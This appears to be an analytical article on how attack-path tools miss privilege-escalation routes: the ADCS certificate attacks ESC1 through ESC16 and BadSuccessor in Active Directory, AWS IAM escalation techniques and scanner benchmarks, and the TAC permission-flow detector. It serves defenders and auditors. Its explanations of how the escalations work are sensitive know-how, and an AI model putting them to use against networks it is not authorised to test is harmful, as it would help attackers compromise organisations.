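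SpecterOps' *ADCS Attack Paths in BloodHound — Part 3* (2024) describes configurations in which the patch does not prevent attacks. In ESC9, the template makes the CA leave out the identifier, and at least one domain controller still accepts certificates without it. In ESC10, a domain controller allows an older matching method that ignores the identifier. BloodHound has two edge types for each of these attacks, one for changing a user name and one for changing a computer's network name. It also has two for ESC6, which differ by login protocol. BloodHound 5.7.0 added the second edge type for all three attacks (SpecterOps, 2024).

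All of these edges except the first form of ESC6 depend on the domain controller settings that an ordinary account normally cannot read. SpecterOps suggests that penetration testers who lack those settings edit the collected file by hand and assume the settings are weak. This can reveal real paths but may also add false ones.

Whether an attack path exists can also change without anyone editing the certificate template. Microsoft introduced the stricter matching in stages so that older certificates would keep working. When SpecterOps described the edges in September 2024, Microsoft had already postponed full enforcement three times. Once every domain controller enforces the stricter rule, ESC9 as BloodHound models it no longer works.

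#### The relay edges

ESC8, a relay attack, took longer. In a relay attack, the attacker induces a computer to log in to a machine the attacker controls and passes the login messages on to a second server, which then treats the attacker as that computer. NTLM, an older Windows login protocol, permits this unless the second server has particular protections. In ESC8, the second server is a website where users and computers can request certificates, and the attacker gets a certificate for the victim computer. If the victim is a domain controller, the attacker can take over the domain.

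Schroeder and Christensen regarded ESC8 as the only one of their eight attacks caused by insecure design rather than an administrator's mistake. The optional websites lacked relay protection by default, so an organization could be exposed without having given anyone an unusual permission.

BloodHound's relay edges start at Authenticated Users, a built-in group that includes practically every account that has logged in. *The Renaissance of NTLM Relay Attacks* (Shamir, 2025) explains that they lead to the computer the attacker could compromise, and that they cover relays to file-sharing and directory services as well as the certificate service. *2025-04-03 Release Notes (v7.2.1)* (SpecterOps, 2025) lists improvements to these edges before their general release. SpecterOps made the edges generally available in version 7.3.0 on 22 April 2025, three years and ten months after the 2021 paper.

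One edge from such a group changes the result for nearly everyone. Suppose a network has 5,000 user accounts and none has a known path to the domain. One relay edge to a domain controller gives all 5,000 a path, although nobody has granted any of them a right over that machine. A template vulnerable to ESC1 has the same effect if every employee can use it.

#### Managing the CA and borrowing a group

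BloodHound missed ESC7 for a different reason. It had the edges, but its path search did not follow them. ESC7 involves two permissions. ManageCA lets its holder change the CA's configuration, including the setting behind ESC6, and ManageCertificates lets its holder approve requests that are waiting for a manager. SpecterOps made both edges traversable in version 8.2.0, more than four years after the paper described the permissions.

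ESC13 works without impersonation. An administrator can link a certificate policy to a group, so that anyone who logs in with a certificate with that policy gets the group's privileges for that session. In Knudsen and Robbins's example, Alice requests a certificate in her own name and logs in with the rights of Enterprise Admins, which controls the whole forest, even though the group's membership list does not include her. BloodHound's edge for this attack runs to the group instead of the domain, and SpecterOps (2024) added it in version 5.9.0.

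#### What is still missing

SpecterOps has no edge for ESC2 in BloodHound because ESC2 does not by itself lead to control of anything in the graph, so the edge would have no end node. ESC2 concerns certificates that work for any purpose or that can sign further certificates. Schroeder and Christensen corrected their account of it five days after publication, after others pointed out that domain controllers do not by default accept logins with certificates signed in this way. An attacker could still use an ESC2 certificate in ways BloodHound does not model, such as signing malicious software.

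ESC5 has the opposite problem, because too many combinations of permissions lead to control of the forest. Knudsen and Robbins describe a version that works in a forest where nobody has installed the certificate service. A principal with enough rights over the Configuration partition can create the necessary objects and build a working certificate system, so an organization cannot rule out certificate attacks just because it has not installed the service.

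The most recent additions date from the second half of 2026. The ESC14 edges represent permission over the attribute that links an account to a certificate, and a broader permission over a set of attributes that includes it. They cover only the form of the attack that SpecterOps calls Scenario A.

SpecterOps' *Release Summary* (2026) lists ESC11 and ESC16 under version 9.10.0, released on 16 November with a new version of SharpHound. It describes this support as analysis of the CA settings associated with the attacks, and does not mention a new edge type for either. In *ESC16*, ruycr4ft explains that the attack involves a CA set to leave the security identifier out of every certificate it issues. An analyst who finds that setting still has to check whether the domain controllers accept certificates without the identifier.

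SpecterOps's documentation listed no edge types for ESC12 or ESC15 at the end of May 2026, and its release notes up to 19 November do not list any as added. Analysts who get a clean result from the current version should therefore check for those two attacks separately, as they had to for ESC1 before 2024.

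## Can a permission judged harmless become an escalation path?

The certificate attacks worked for years before BloodHound could report them. An edge catalog can also fall behind because the system itself changes. In 2023, a reviewer might reasonably have concluded that the right to create objects in an organizational unit led nowhere. Once Microsoft released Windows Server 2025, the same right could lead to control of the whole domain, even though nobody had edited an access rule.

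Organizations often grant the right to create accounts to people who are not senior administrators, since a branch office, for example, may need to add accounts for new staff. The right looked safe because a new account starts with no privileges. On 21 May 2025, Yuval Gordon of the security company Akamai published *BadSuccessor* (Gordon, 2025), which describes an attack that turns this right into control of any account in the domain. The attacker creates an account that Windows accepts as the successor to a more powerful one, which gives the attack its name.

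### How a new account could inherit an old one's privileges

Background programs, such as databases, log in with service accounts. Windows Server 2025 introduced the delegated managed service account (dMSA), which can replace an older service account without anyone having to grant the older account's permissions again.

Suppose a database runs as an account named svc_sql. An administrator creates a dMSA and starts migrating svc_sql to it. Windows writes a link on the dMSA that names svc_sql as the account it replaces, and a matching link on svc_sql. During the migration, each server that logs in as svc_sql gains permission to use the dMSA. When the administrator completes the migration, Windows disables svc_sql and the servers log in as the dMSA.

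The database would stop working if the dMSA lacked svc_sql's access. In the Kerberos login protocol, a domain controller issues a ticket that lists the identifiers of an account and its groups, and other servers use the list to decide what the account may do. Gordon noticed that a dMSA's ticket also listed the identifiers of the replaced account and all of that account's groups. The domain controller added these identifiers based only on the link on the dMSA. It did not check whether a migration had taken place or whether the other account linked back.

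Windows appeared to let only domain administrators run the official migration. But anyone with write access to a dMSA could set its link directly and mark the migration as complete, without any permission over the linked account. That account could be a domain administrator or a domain controller. Gordon found no setting that exempted an account.

Even without an existing dMSA, an attacker who could create dMSAs, or objects of every type, in at least one organizational unit could make a new one there and link it to an administrator. Logging in as the dMSA then gave the attacker the administrator's privileges. The domain controller also supplied the administrator's Kerberos key, which can be used to log in as that account. Gordon thinks Microsoft intended this to let a successor read tickets issued for its predecessor. An attacker could repeat the process to collect the keys of every account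 in the domain, much as in DCSync.

The domain needed at least one domain controller running Windows Server 2025, but did not have to use dMSAs. Sykora (2025) adds in *Understanding & Mitigating BadSuccessor* that the forest also needed a KDS root key, without which nobody can create a dMSA. Forests that use an older kind of managed service account already have this key.

### How many networks had granted the right

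In 91% of the environments Akamai examined, Gordon found users outside Domain Admins with the permissions needed for the attack. He does not say how many environments there were or describe them. SecurityWeek's *Akamai, Microsoft Disagree on Severity of Unpatched ‘BadSuccessor’ Flaw* reports that the figure came from Akamai's customer data, and that one such user was enough for an environment to count. The figure therefore covers one company's customers and does not distinguish a network with one such user from one with thousands. Some of these users may also have been highly trusted, because Active Directory has other powerful groups besides Domain Admins.

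A second count excludes the most trusted administrators. *The (Near) Return of the King* (Goins, 2025) cites Martin Sohn's analysis of all active customer environments in BloodHound Enterprise. Every environment with data had principals outside Tier Zero (the accounts and systems that can control the whole environment) that could create objects in an organizational unit. These are again one company's customers, and Goins does not say how many there were, but both counts suggest that the permission was very common.

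Neither count measures how many networks an attacker could have taken over at the time. In June 2025, Tenable's *Frequently Asked Questions About BadSuccessor* (2025) reported that 0.7% of Active Directory domains in a subset of the company's data had a Windows Server 2025 domain controller. Tenable noted that other reported figures seemed to be higher. The percentages can't be multiplied together because the samples differ too much. But if Tenable's figure is even roughly right, most networks that had granted the permission would not be open to this attack until they installed their first Windows Server 2025 domain controller.

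### Microsoft's rating and the patch

Gordon reported the attack to Microsoft on 1 April 2025. Microsoft confirmed it but rated it moderate severity, below the threshold for an immediate fix. According to Gordon, Microsoft reasoned that an attacker would need specific permissions over a dMSA, which suggested the attacker already had elevated privileges. For attackers who created their own dMSA, Microsoft pointed to KB5008383, its existing guidance on the risks of the create-object right.

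Akamai disagreed. Gordon argued that anyone with this right over a single organizational unit could compromise any user in the domain. Gordon had also found no sign that existing tools or practices treated the right as critical.

Microsoft and Akamai disagree mainly about whether the right to create objects is itself an elevated privilege. Microsoft's guidance shows that the company already saw some risk in it. But the two counts suggest that organizations commonly gave this right to people they would not have trusted with control of the domain, so Akamai's argument was stronger.

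The guidance also gave only partial protection. Whoever creates an object normally becomes its owner, and an owner can change the object's permissions by default. One of the two settings in KB5008383 removes that default for dMSAs and similar accounts, while the other limits which attributes a creator can fill in. Sykora explains that each setting blocks a route the other leaves open, so an organization needed both. Neither could stop someone who had full control of the organizational unit.

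Akamai published the details before a patch existed, and SecurityWeek reports that some researchers criticized the company for this. Others replied that Microsoft had a history of misjudging serious flaws. Public attack tools soon appeared, although Tenable knew of no real attacks as of 2 June.

Microsoft patched the flaw, CVE-2025-53779, on 12 August 2025. *BadSuccessor Is Dead, Long Live BadSuccessor(?)* (Gordon, 2025) reports that ordinary users could still write the link, which Gordon had expected the patch to prevent, but that a patched domain controller refuses to issue the ticket unless the two accounts link to each other. An attacker therefore needs write access to the target account as well as to the dMSA.

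In October 2025, Goins, a consultant at SpecterOps, showed that this still leaves a useful attack. It has three conditions:

- The attacker can create objects in an organizational unit.
- The attacker can write to the target account, or at least to the two attributes that form its side of the link.
- The domain has a Windows Server 2025 domain controller.

Goins points out that write access to an account does not always give an attacker control of it. Of the three established ways to turn write access into a takeover, two require the certificate service, and the third usually works only against computers. If the target was a user and the network had no certificate service, the attacker generally had to obtain data encrypted with the user's password and try to guess the password. A strong password could defeat that attack, but the BadSuccessor technique works however strong the password is.

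BloodHound already had a traversable edge, GenericWrite, for broad write access to an account, so the remaining attack makes some existing edges more reliable. A reported path through a user account that might once have failed in a well-defended network now works if the attacker can also create a dMSA. SpecterOps's March 2026 lists had no edge type for the two link attributes, so no listed edge covered an attacker who could write only those.

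### What BloodHound could find

SpecterOps released BloodHound 7.4.0 on 27 May 2025, six days after Akamai's publication. In the release notes, it referred users to Sykora's article and its queries but listed no new edge for the attack.

Sykora's query looks for principals outside Tier Zero that have full control of an organizational unit, ownership of it, the right to change its permissions, or the right to take ownership. Any of these four relationships means the principal either already has the create-object right or can obtain it. BloodHound had edge types for all four, so the query needed no new data or rules.

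The query does not find principals who have only the create-object right, such as the user "weak" in Gordon's demonstration, who could create any kind of object in an organizational unit named "temp". The query also covers only organizational units, although Sykora warns that attackers may be able to create dMSAs in other containers.

Other tools filled the gap. Akamai published a script that lists who can create dMSAs and in which organizational units. Netwrix's *New Research* announced a test version of PingCastle, an Active Directory auditing tool, that checked organizational units for risky permissions, including the create-object right. As with Certipy, analysts still had to combine the results with BloodHound's graph by hand.

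BloodHound does not appear to have gained an edge since then for the right to create objects in an organizational unit. SpecterOps had been gradually expanding BloodHound's coverage of organizational units, but it added collection of GenericWrite permissions over them only in September 2024 (SpecterOps, 2024), and GenericWrite does not include the right to create objects. The collector changes SpecterOps announced in May and July 2025 concerned other data, such as trusts between domains and read-only domain controllers.

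In March 2026, SpecterOps's lists of traversable and non-traversable edge types did not include the create-object right. At the end of May, SpecterOps had no documentation page for such an edge. Its release highlights up to 26 October do not mention one, but highlights can omit small changes. On 1 December, its list of edges created in post-processing included a new edge for the certificate attack ESC16 but none for BadSuccessor. However, that list would not show an edge drawn directly from a single permission.

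Goins refers to a "CreateChild edge" over an organizational unit, using the technical name for the right. Goins probably meant the permission itself, since no edge type of that name appears in the lists published five months later. Sohn's analysis does not prove that BloodHound collected the right separately either, because BloodHound already modelled full control, which includes it.

Since the patch, a simple edge to the whole domain from everyone who holds the right would be wrong on any network with updated domain controllers. An accurate rule would have to check the domain controllers' versions and patches.

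The rule would also have to account for entries that deny access, which BloodHound's model leaves out. Sykora, a SpecterOps researcher, published a script that adds such entries to each organizational unit to block the creation of dMSAs. A single denial at the top of the domain would not be enough, because Windows checks permissions set directly on an organizational unit before inherited ones. A rule that ignored denials would report false paths on unpatched networks that had followed Sykora's advice.

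### How long a judgement of "harmless" lasts

The same entry in Active Directory has had at least three meanings, depending on the domain controllers.

| Domain controllers | What someone with the right to create any object in one organizational unit could do |
|---|---|
| None running Windows Server 2025 | Create objects there, which most organizations treated as low risk |
| At least one running Windows Server 2025, before the patch | Take over any account in the domain |
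| At least one running Windows Server 2025, all patched | Take over accounts whose side of the link they can also write |

A 2022 search that found no path through the create-object right did not miss BadSuccessor, because dMSAs did not exist yet. Its result became out of date when the organization installed a Windows Server 2025 domain controller, whereas a 2022 search that missed a certificate attack was already wrong when the analyst ran it. In the earlier notation, T(s), what the account could really come to control, grew while the permissions and the tool's catalog C stayed the same. A new scan with the same tool would therefore have given the same clean result. Even a catalog that covered every possible technique in 2022 would have become incomplete.

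An organization could easily have missed this when it happened. The team that installs domain controllers may not be the team that reviews permissions, and the installation does not change any permission entry on the organizational unit. Access reviews that look only at new or altered permissions would therefore have missed it.

Broad permissions are especially prone to this problem. Permission to create every type of object allowed the attack because it automatically covered a type introduced after the administrator had granted it. Permission to create only user accounts was not enough. New AWS services have also led to new escalation techniques.

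A judgement that a permission is harmless applies to particular versions of the software, so reviewers should record those versions with the result. Netwrix notes that PingCastle's BadSuccessor warning does not appear if the domain has no Windows Server 2025 domain controller, although users can still find the risky permissions in a separate table. An analyst who reads only the warnings would need to check again after the next server upgrade.

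Removing unnecessary permissions reduces reliance on such checks. Tenable's *BadSuccessor Dangerous dMSA Permissions* recommends letting only trusted users create or modify dMSAs, even on patched systems. An organization could also replace permission to create every type of object with permission to create only user accounts. This would protect against new object types, though Microsoft could still change what a user account can do.

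## How many documented AWS escalation techniques do scanners miss?

Researchers have measured missing edge types most often on AWS. They list escalation techniques, build test accounts in which each one works, run the tools and count how many techniques the tools find. The results vary widely. Prowler found 31 of 32 techniques in one test, while a survey of 65 techniques listed 27 that no open-source tool could detect. PMapper found 24 of 31 techniques in one test and 14 of the same 31 in another, although both testers reported using version 1.1.5.

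### A test built from a list of 21

Most of this work goes back to a list of 21 escalation methods that Spencer Gietzen of Rhino Security Labs published in 2018. Eight of them change the policies that control access, for example by writing a new version of a policy that already applies to the attacker. Three let the attacker log in as another user, through a new access key or a new or changed password. One adds the attacker to a group, and one rewrites the rule about who may assume a role. In six, the attacker passes a role to a new resource, such as a virtual machine or a Lambda function. The last two take over an existing resource, either a Lambda function or a development server in Glue, Amazon's data-processing service.

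In 2019, Gerben Kleijn of the security company Bishop Fox showed how to carry out all 21 methods by hand, which required first creating dozens of users, roles and policies. Seth Art, who then worked at the same company, looked for an easier way to set this up, found none, and wrote IAM Vulnerable. According to Bishop Fox, it creates over 250 of these resources in a spare AWS account. Art had first assumed that only 21 methods existed, but by September 2021 IAM Vulnerable included 31.

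Art then tested four tools on the 31 techniques. Splitting the results between Gietzen's original methods and the ten later additions shows how much each group contributed to each tool's score.

| Tool | Found of the original 21 | Found of the ten additions | Total of 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMapper | 15 | 7 | 22 |
| Pacu | 21 | 0 | 21 |
| Cloudsplaining | 19 | 0 | 19 |
| AWSPX | 13 | 1 | 14 |

Pacu found exactly the methods that its maker, Rhino Security Labs, had listed. PMapper came third on the original 21 methods and first overall only because of the methods Art added, mostly from PMapper's own source code. Taking test cases from a tool's own catalog favors that tool, so PMapper's narrow lead over Pacu means little. AWSPX scored lowest partly because it covered only three AWS services.

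All four tools missed the same three techniques: sending a login key to a running virtual machine, updating an existing CloudFormation stack (a group of AWS resources that the service creates from one template), and generating a link that opens an existing SageMaker notebook. An analyst who ran all four tools would still have missed about 10% of the list.

Bishop Fox acknowledged that the test had limits. It presented each technique in its simplest form, so a tool that passed could still miss the technique in a real account. It also did not credit tools for detecting techniques outside the list, although Art thought they probably detected some. The totals do not count false alarms. AWSPX, for example, ignored rules that deny access, so it could report a path that such a rule blocked.

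Unit 42 later ran three of these tools on the same 31 techniques to evaluate IAM-Deescalate, its program for repairing risky accounts. A newer version of PMapper found 24, while Pacu again found 21 and Cloudsplaining again found 19. All three missed the login key and the notebook link.

IAM-Deescalate uses PMapper to find accounts that can escalate, then adds a policy denying each one the permissions it would need. It repaired all 24 accounts that PMapper had flagged but none of the seven that PMapper had missed. A second PMapper scan then reported no escalation, although those seven accounts could still escalate and Pacu could detect five of them. Rescanning with the tool used to select the repairs therefore could not show whether the account was safe.

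After the repair, Cloudsplaining still flagged 14 accounts that were now safe, because it scanned each policy separately and did not account for the new denials.

### How the list outgrew the tools

By December 2025, Art had joined the monitoring company Datadog and published pathfinding.cloud, a public library of AWS escalation techniques. It held 65 entries, more than twice as many as IAM Vulnerable in 2021. Each entry lists the permissions an attacker needs, the other conditions that must hold, and the open-source tools that detect the technique. Datadog Security Labs reported that 27 of the 65 techniques (42%) were not detected by any of the tools it had evaluated.

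The 42% counts only techniques that every tool missed, so each tool missed at least that share. In 2021, all four tools tested missed three of 31 techniques, or about 10%. The rise is large, but the two tests did not use the same tools. Datadog's announcement does not name every tool behind the 42% figure. The library's documentation refers to PMapper, Cloudsplaining and Prowler, according to haitmg.pl's *5 AWS IAM Privesc Scanners vs 57 Paths* (2026), a benchmark by the developer of another scanner.

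The announcement doesn't include a score for each tool either, but readers can filter the library's data to see which techniques a particular tool misses. Where possible, an entry links to the line of a tool's code that detects the technique. The survey therefore seems to measure, at least partly, whether a tool has a rule for each technique, and a tool with the right rule can still miss a path in a real account.

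#### Why the gap grew

Datadog blames part of the gap on abandoned tools. PMapper, the clearest example, was last released in January 2022 and does not run on Python 3.10 or later. Nobody is likely to add support for App Runner, an AWS service for running web applications.

Some developers also do not know about the latest research. A maintained tool can still miss techniques if nobody updates its list of them. Cloudsplaining had a release in October 2025, but haitmg.pl estimates that the tool's list last grew meaningfully around 2020.

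Other techniques are so close to known ones that nobody had written them down. Gietzen's 2018 list included passing a role to a new CloudFormation stack. Passing a role to a CloudFormation StackSet, which creates stacks in several places from one template, works in much the same way, but Datadog found no earlier documentation of it. Despite the similarity, a rule that checks for the permission to create a stack does not match the permissions for a StackSet.

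Such variations keep appearing because many new AWS services accept roles. Art warned in 2021 that every service to which a user can pass a role needed checking. Among the techniques PMapper missed in the 2025 library, two involve App Runner and one involves an Amazon Bedrock tool that runs code for AI agents.

#### What counts as one technique

The 42% also depends on how Datadog divides techniques into entries. An attacker who can change a Lambda function's code but can't run the function has to wait for something else to run it before the change takes effect. Datadog lists this separately from the case where the attacker can also run the function, because some tools detect only one of the two. Similarly, it has three entries for passing a role to a new Lambda function, depending on how the attacker gets the function to run, while Rhino's list had two.

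One missing rule can therefore count as several misses in one list and as a single miss in another. This also makes it hard to compare the catalog sizes that tools advertise. haitmg.pl (2026) reports that a scanner called Heimdall covers more than 85 escalation paths, more than Datadog's whole library. Heimdall may cover techniques that Datadog had not listed, or it may divide the same ones more finely.

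#### Whether the figure is still current

*Pathfinding.cloud, Prompt Injection Taxonomy, and spectacular vulnerability disclosure write-ups* (Art and Maher, 2026) still gave the total as 65 in January 2026. The library has probably grown since then, because Art announced more than a dozen new techniques in June. Datadog Security Labs' *Pathfinding Labs* (2026) describes over 100 test environments, but only about 65 were built to check the library's entries. Datadog later added the others to cover multi-step routes, attacks between accounts and general configuration mistakes.

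At least one major tool, Prowler, has since closed part of the gap that Datadog reported. Prowler added searches for the Bedrock technique in version 5.18.0. According to Prowler's *Attack Paths*, the scanner now also has a graph feature with built-in searches, some of them based on Datadog's library.

SpecterOps has also extended BloodHound to AWS, but too late for any of these tests to include it. Its *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* (2026) announced support in the commercial version in July, and its *AWSHound* (2026) introduced a free collector in August. At launch, the commercial version covered the services that SpecterOps most often used for escalation in its own penetration tests, so it is more likely to miss techniques that SpecterOps rarely uses.

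### When a tool's author writes the test

The haitmg.pl benchmark, from April 2026, gives the per-tool scores that Datadog's announcement left out. Its author develops a scanner called cloud-audit and acknowledges that this biases the results. Of the 57 techniques, 25 come from cloud-audit's catalog. The other 32 come from IAM Vulnerable and consist of the 31 used in the earlier tests plus one involving a group with an administrator policy.

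| Tool | Found of 57 | Of the 32 from IAM Vulnerable | Of the 25 from cloud-audit's catalog |
|---|---|---|---|
| cloud-audit | 53 | 28 | 25 |
| Prowler | 37 | 31 | 6 |
| Cloudsplaining | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| PMapper | 19 | 14 | 5 |
| CloudFox | 4 | 1 | 3 |

cloud-audit leads by 16 techniques on the full set, but Prowler leads by three on the neutral subset. The perfect score in the last column says almost nothing about cloud-audit, since its author wrote both the rules and that part of the test. The column is more informative about the other four tools, which together missed 15 of the 25.

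Together, those four tools found all 32 older techniques. Prowler alone found all three that every tool missed in 2021. Someone tends to write a rule for a technique once it has been on a public list for several years, so a test made of old techniques overstates the tools' coverage.

Some of the 15 shared misses may not be escalation techniques. One is disabling an account's multi-factor authentication, which helps only an attacker who has or can get the password. Another is reading a stored setting, which helps only if the setting contains a secret. Datadog launched its library without techniques that only read data because Art was unsure whether they belonged. A stricter definition would shorten the benchmark's list and lower the other tools' miss rates.

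cloud-audit's own four misses also involve matters of definition. In two of them, the attacker can add permissions to a role but has no permission to assume it, and cloud-audit reports the technique only if the attacker can do both. The other two start from an account that is already an administrator, which cloud-audit ignores because such an account has nothing to gain. The author defends both choices as ways to keep the report short.

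The scoring also introduced errors. The author searched each tool's output for the names of the test accounts and techniques. At first this gave CloudFox 36 detections, because it lists every role in the account, dangerous or not. The corrected score was four. CloudFox is meant to help a penetration tester explore an account by hand, so even the corrected score is a poor measure of its usefulness. The author warns that other tools' scores may contain similar mistakes.

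Prowler's score may understate what it could do at the time. haitmg.pl attributes Prowler's detections to policy checks and does not mention its graph feature, introduced several versions earlier. Prowler's only miss among the 32 was a chain of three role assumptions, the kind of route that graph search is good at finding.

### Why PMapper found 24 techniques in one test and 14 in another

PMapper appears in all three of the tests that scored tools individually. The 31 techniques they share fall into six groups.

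| Technique | Bishop Fox, version 1.1.3 | Unit 42, version 1.1.5 | haitmg.pl, version 1.1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get another user's login (3) | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Attach or write a policy (6) | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Change a policy version, group or trust rule (4) | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Pass a role to something new (10) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Take over an existing resource (7) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Follow a chain of roles (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
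| Total (31) | 22 | 24 | 14 |

The two misses in the "something new" group were Glue and Data Pipeline, a service for moving data, each time. In a comment on the results, haitmg.pl says PMapper found both, but the site's detailed table marks them as missed. The table is probably right, because the two earlier tests also recorded them as misses.

A change in PMapper version could explain the small difference between Bishop Fox's and Unit 42's results. The newer version found two more techniques, changing a user's password and updating a CloudFormation stack. But this version may not have been the standard release. Palo Alto Networks' *IAM-Deescalate helps mitigate privilege escalation risk in AWS identity and access management* has users replace two of PMapper's files with its own, including one that gathers data for the graph. If Unit 42 did the same for its test, "version 1.1.5" refers to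 different programs in the last two columns.

Some of the later misses are probably due to missing prerequisites. PMapper draws an edge only if the account contains something for the attacker to take over, such as a Lambda function that already runs as an administrator role. Bishop Fox put all the prerequisites in place. haitmg.pl mentions deploying a Lambda function that does nothing, but not what role it had. If the function had no powerful role, PMapper was right to draw no edge, and the benchmark wrongly counted this as a miss. Prowler and Cloudsplaining would report the permission either way.

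The same could apply to the three techniques for getting another user's login. Creating an access key for another user makes an attacker an administrator only if that user is already an administrator or can become one. A new test account may have no such user.

haitmg.pl gives a different explanation, which is that PMapper looks only for paths to administrator. This fits several of the misses among the 25 techniques from cloud-audit's catalog. One of them lets an outsider run a privileged Lambda function without gaining control of the function's role. PMapper has no reason to report that as a path to administrator, even if the function can delete a company's database. Datadog therefore lists the conditions for gaining administrator access separately from those for gaining any additional permissions, since an ordinary account with access to sensitive data can also be worth taking over.

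It does not obviously explain the six techniques for attaching or writing a policy. A user who can attach an administrator policy to their own account can become an administrator in one step. PMapper may have counted these users as administrators from the start, since they can effectively do everything. It would then not report them as escalating, and a search for escalation warnings would record six misses. It is unclear whether this happened, and the scoring by name could also have caused the misses.

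An organization choosing a tool can't resolve this from the published totals, but it can run its own tests, and Datadog's labs make that easier. Each lab creates a library entry's dangerous configuration in a spare account and includes a script that carries out the attack, so a tester can confirm that the path works before checking whether the tool reports it.

### The techniques that no test includes

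Each miss rate in these tests is the share of published techniques that a tool misses. A defender would rather know what share of all working AWS techniques the tool misses, published or not, but nobody has a list of them all.

A scanner's measured coverage depends heavily on which list of techniques it is tested against. In 2021, Pacu found 100% of Rhino's original list and 68% of Bishop Fox's longer one. A tool that knew only those 21 methods would find about a third of Datadog's 65. Its measured coverage would have fallen because other people had published more techniques, even though its report on the same account would be unchanged.

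Datadog's count of 65 left out techniques that no one had found yet. In June 2026, Art announced over a dozen new ones in *Discovering New AWS Privilege Escalation Paths with an AI-Driven Workflow* (2026). Art had used language models to suggest possible attacks and automated tests to reject those that did not work. Conference Intel's *Discovering New AWS Privilege Escalation Paths with an AI-Driven Workflow* (2026), an AI-written summary of the talk, puts the number at 17. A tool that detected every technique in the 2025 library would have had a measured miss rate of zero but could still have missed all of the new ones.

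Suppose Datadog adds 13 of the new techniques to its library and the tools it evaluated in 2025 detect none of them. The number missed by every tool would rise from 27 of 65 to 40 of 78, or from 42% to 51%. The tools would be no worse than before, because the increase would come from 13 misses that nobody knew about when the earlier figure was calculated.

The miss rate is probably higher among unpublished techniques than published ones, because developers often write their rules after reading about an attack. It isn't necessarily 100%, because a tool's developer can know about a technique before the people who compile the lists do. For example, PMapper already had rules for most of the ten techniques that Art later added to Rhino's list.

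Published tests can still show that a tool has a serious gap. If it misses 12 techniques in a fair test, it misses at least 12 techniques that work in AWS. But the percentage it misses in the test is not a minimum for its true miss rate, which could be higher or lower depending on how many other techniques work in AWS and how many of those the tool covers.

The overlap between two lists of escalation techniques can't easily be used to estimate how many techniques remain undiscovered. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way. They mark and release one catch, then count the marked fish in a second. If most of the second catch is marked, the lake probably holds few fish they have not seen. This method assumes that the first catch does not affect the second, but the lists of techniques draw on one another. Art built IAM Vulnerable from Rhino's list and PMapper's code, and cloud-audit's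 author designed the 2026 benchmark in response to Datadog's library. Such lists overlap more than independent ones would, so the calculation would make the number of undiscovered techniques look too small.

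## Can a catalog be derived from the full list of cloud operations?

The lists in those tests grew as people published techniques, so they left out any technique that nobody had noticed. Someone could instead build a catalog from AWS's published reference, which names the operations its services support, such as reading a stored file or changing a function's code. They would check whether each operation can move permissions from one identity to another.

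*TAC* (Hu and Wang, 2023) describes a detector built this way. According to the paper's 2026 revision, Hu and Wang reviewed more than 14,000 AWS operations by hand and condensed the relevant ones into 219 rules. The detector found every escalation in three sets of test accounts. PMapper, Pacu and Cloudsplaining all missed the escalations in the two accounts that came from real companies.

### From 14,000 operations to 219 templates

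Hu and Wang use "entity" for anything that can have permissions, including users, groups, roles and resources such as virtual machines. A permission flow is a link through which one entity's permissions can reach another. A flow is enabled if permissions pass through it now, and disabled if they do not but some operation could allow them to.

Each of the 219 rules is a template with three parts: the type of entity that supplies the permissions (the source), the type that receives them (the sink), and the operations that can enable a flow between the two. One template has "group" as its source, "user" as its sink, and a single operation, which adds a user to a group. Templates serve the same purpose as edge types, but their arrows point in the opposite direction to BloodHound's. In TAC, the arrow runs from the group to the user because the permissions flow that way.

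To write the templates, Hu and Wang read the documentation for each operation, decided whether it could enable a flow, and grouped the operations that connect the same two types of entity. They sorted the templates into five categories.

| Category | What the attacker does | Example | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission request | Asks AWS to give an entity more permissions | Attach a policy to one's own account | 15 |
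| Permission delegation | Uses one entity to get permissions granted to another | Update a CloudFormation stack so that a Lambda function gets a different role | 149 |
| Permission inheritance | Links an entity to one that already has the permissions | Add a user to a group | 6 |
| Code execution | Runs code inside something that has the permissions | Change a Lambda function's code | 42 |
| Credential takeover | Creates or resets another entity's login | Create an access key for another user | 7 |

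Delegation accounts for more than two thirds of the templates, probably because many AWS services can receive a role and each new pair of types needs its own template. The 219 templates can't be compared directly with the 65 entries in Datadog's library, because one template can cover several operations, while Datadog sometimes has several entries for different uses of the same operation.

A full review can raise questions about an operation before anyone documents an attack that uses it. Someone working through AWS's list would eventually have reached the StackSet operations and had to ask whether they could pass on a role, even if Datadog had not yet documented the StackSet technique.

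### How the detector finds an escalation

TAC turns an AWS account into a permission flow graph, G = (E, F, A, W). E is the set of entities and F is the set of possible flows between them. A(e) is the set of permissions that entity e has, and W records whether each flow is enabled.

The user of the detector chooses an untrusted entity, which the attacker is assumed to control, and a target permission, which the attacker wants. TAC discards every permission except the target and those that can enable a flow according to some template. It then spreads the remaining permissions through the enabled flows with this formula:

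A′(e₂) = A(e₂) ∪ ⋃ A(e₁), where the union covers every e₁ with an enabled flow to e₂.

At each step, every entity keeps its permissions and gains those of every entity that feeds into it. TAC repeats this step until nothing changes, a state called a fixed point. It always reaches one because the step never removes a permission and there are only finitely many to add.

The paper's main example is based on the 2019 data breach at the bank Capital One. The attacker controls a virtual machine, Service 1, and wants Perm 1, which allows reading stored files. The machine runs with Role 2, whose only permission, Perm 3, lets its holder assume Role 1. Role 1 has Perm 1. It also has Perm 2, which lets its holder assume Role 2.

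The account also has two users, both in Group 1, which has Perm 2. User 1 is already using Role 1, and User 2 is using Role 2. Five of the 12 possible flows are enabled at the start: from the group to each user, from Role 1 to User 1, and from Role 2 to User 2 and to the machine.

| Entity | Permissions at the start | After spreading | After the machine uses Perm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
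| Role 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Role 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| User 1 | None | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| User 2 | None | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Service 1 (the attacker's machine) | None | 3 | 1, 2, 3 |

One round of spreading produces the third column. A second round changes nothing, because the group and the two roles supply permissions but receive none. The machine now has Perm 3 but not the target.

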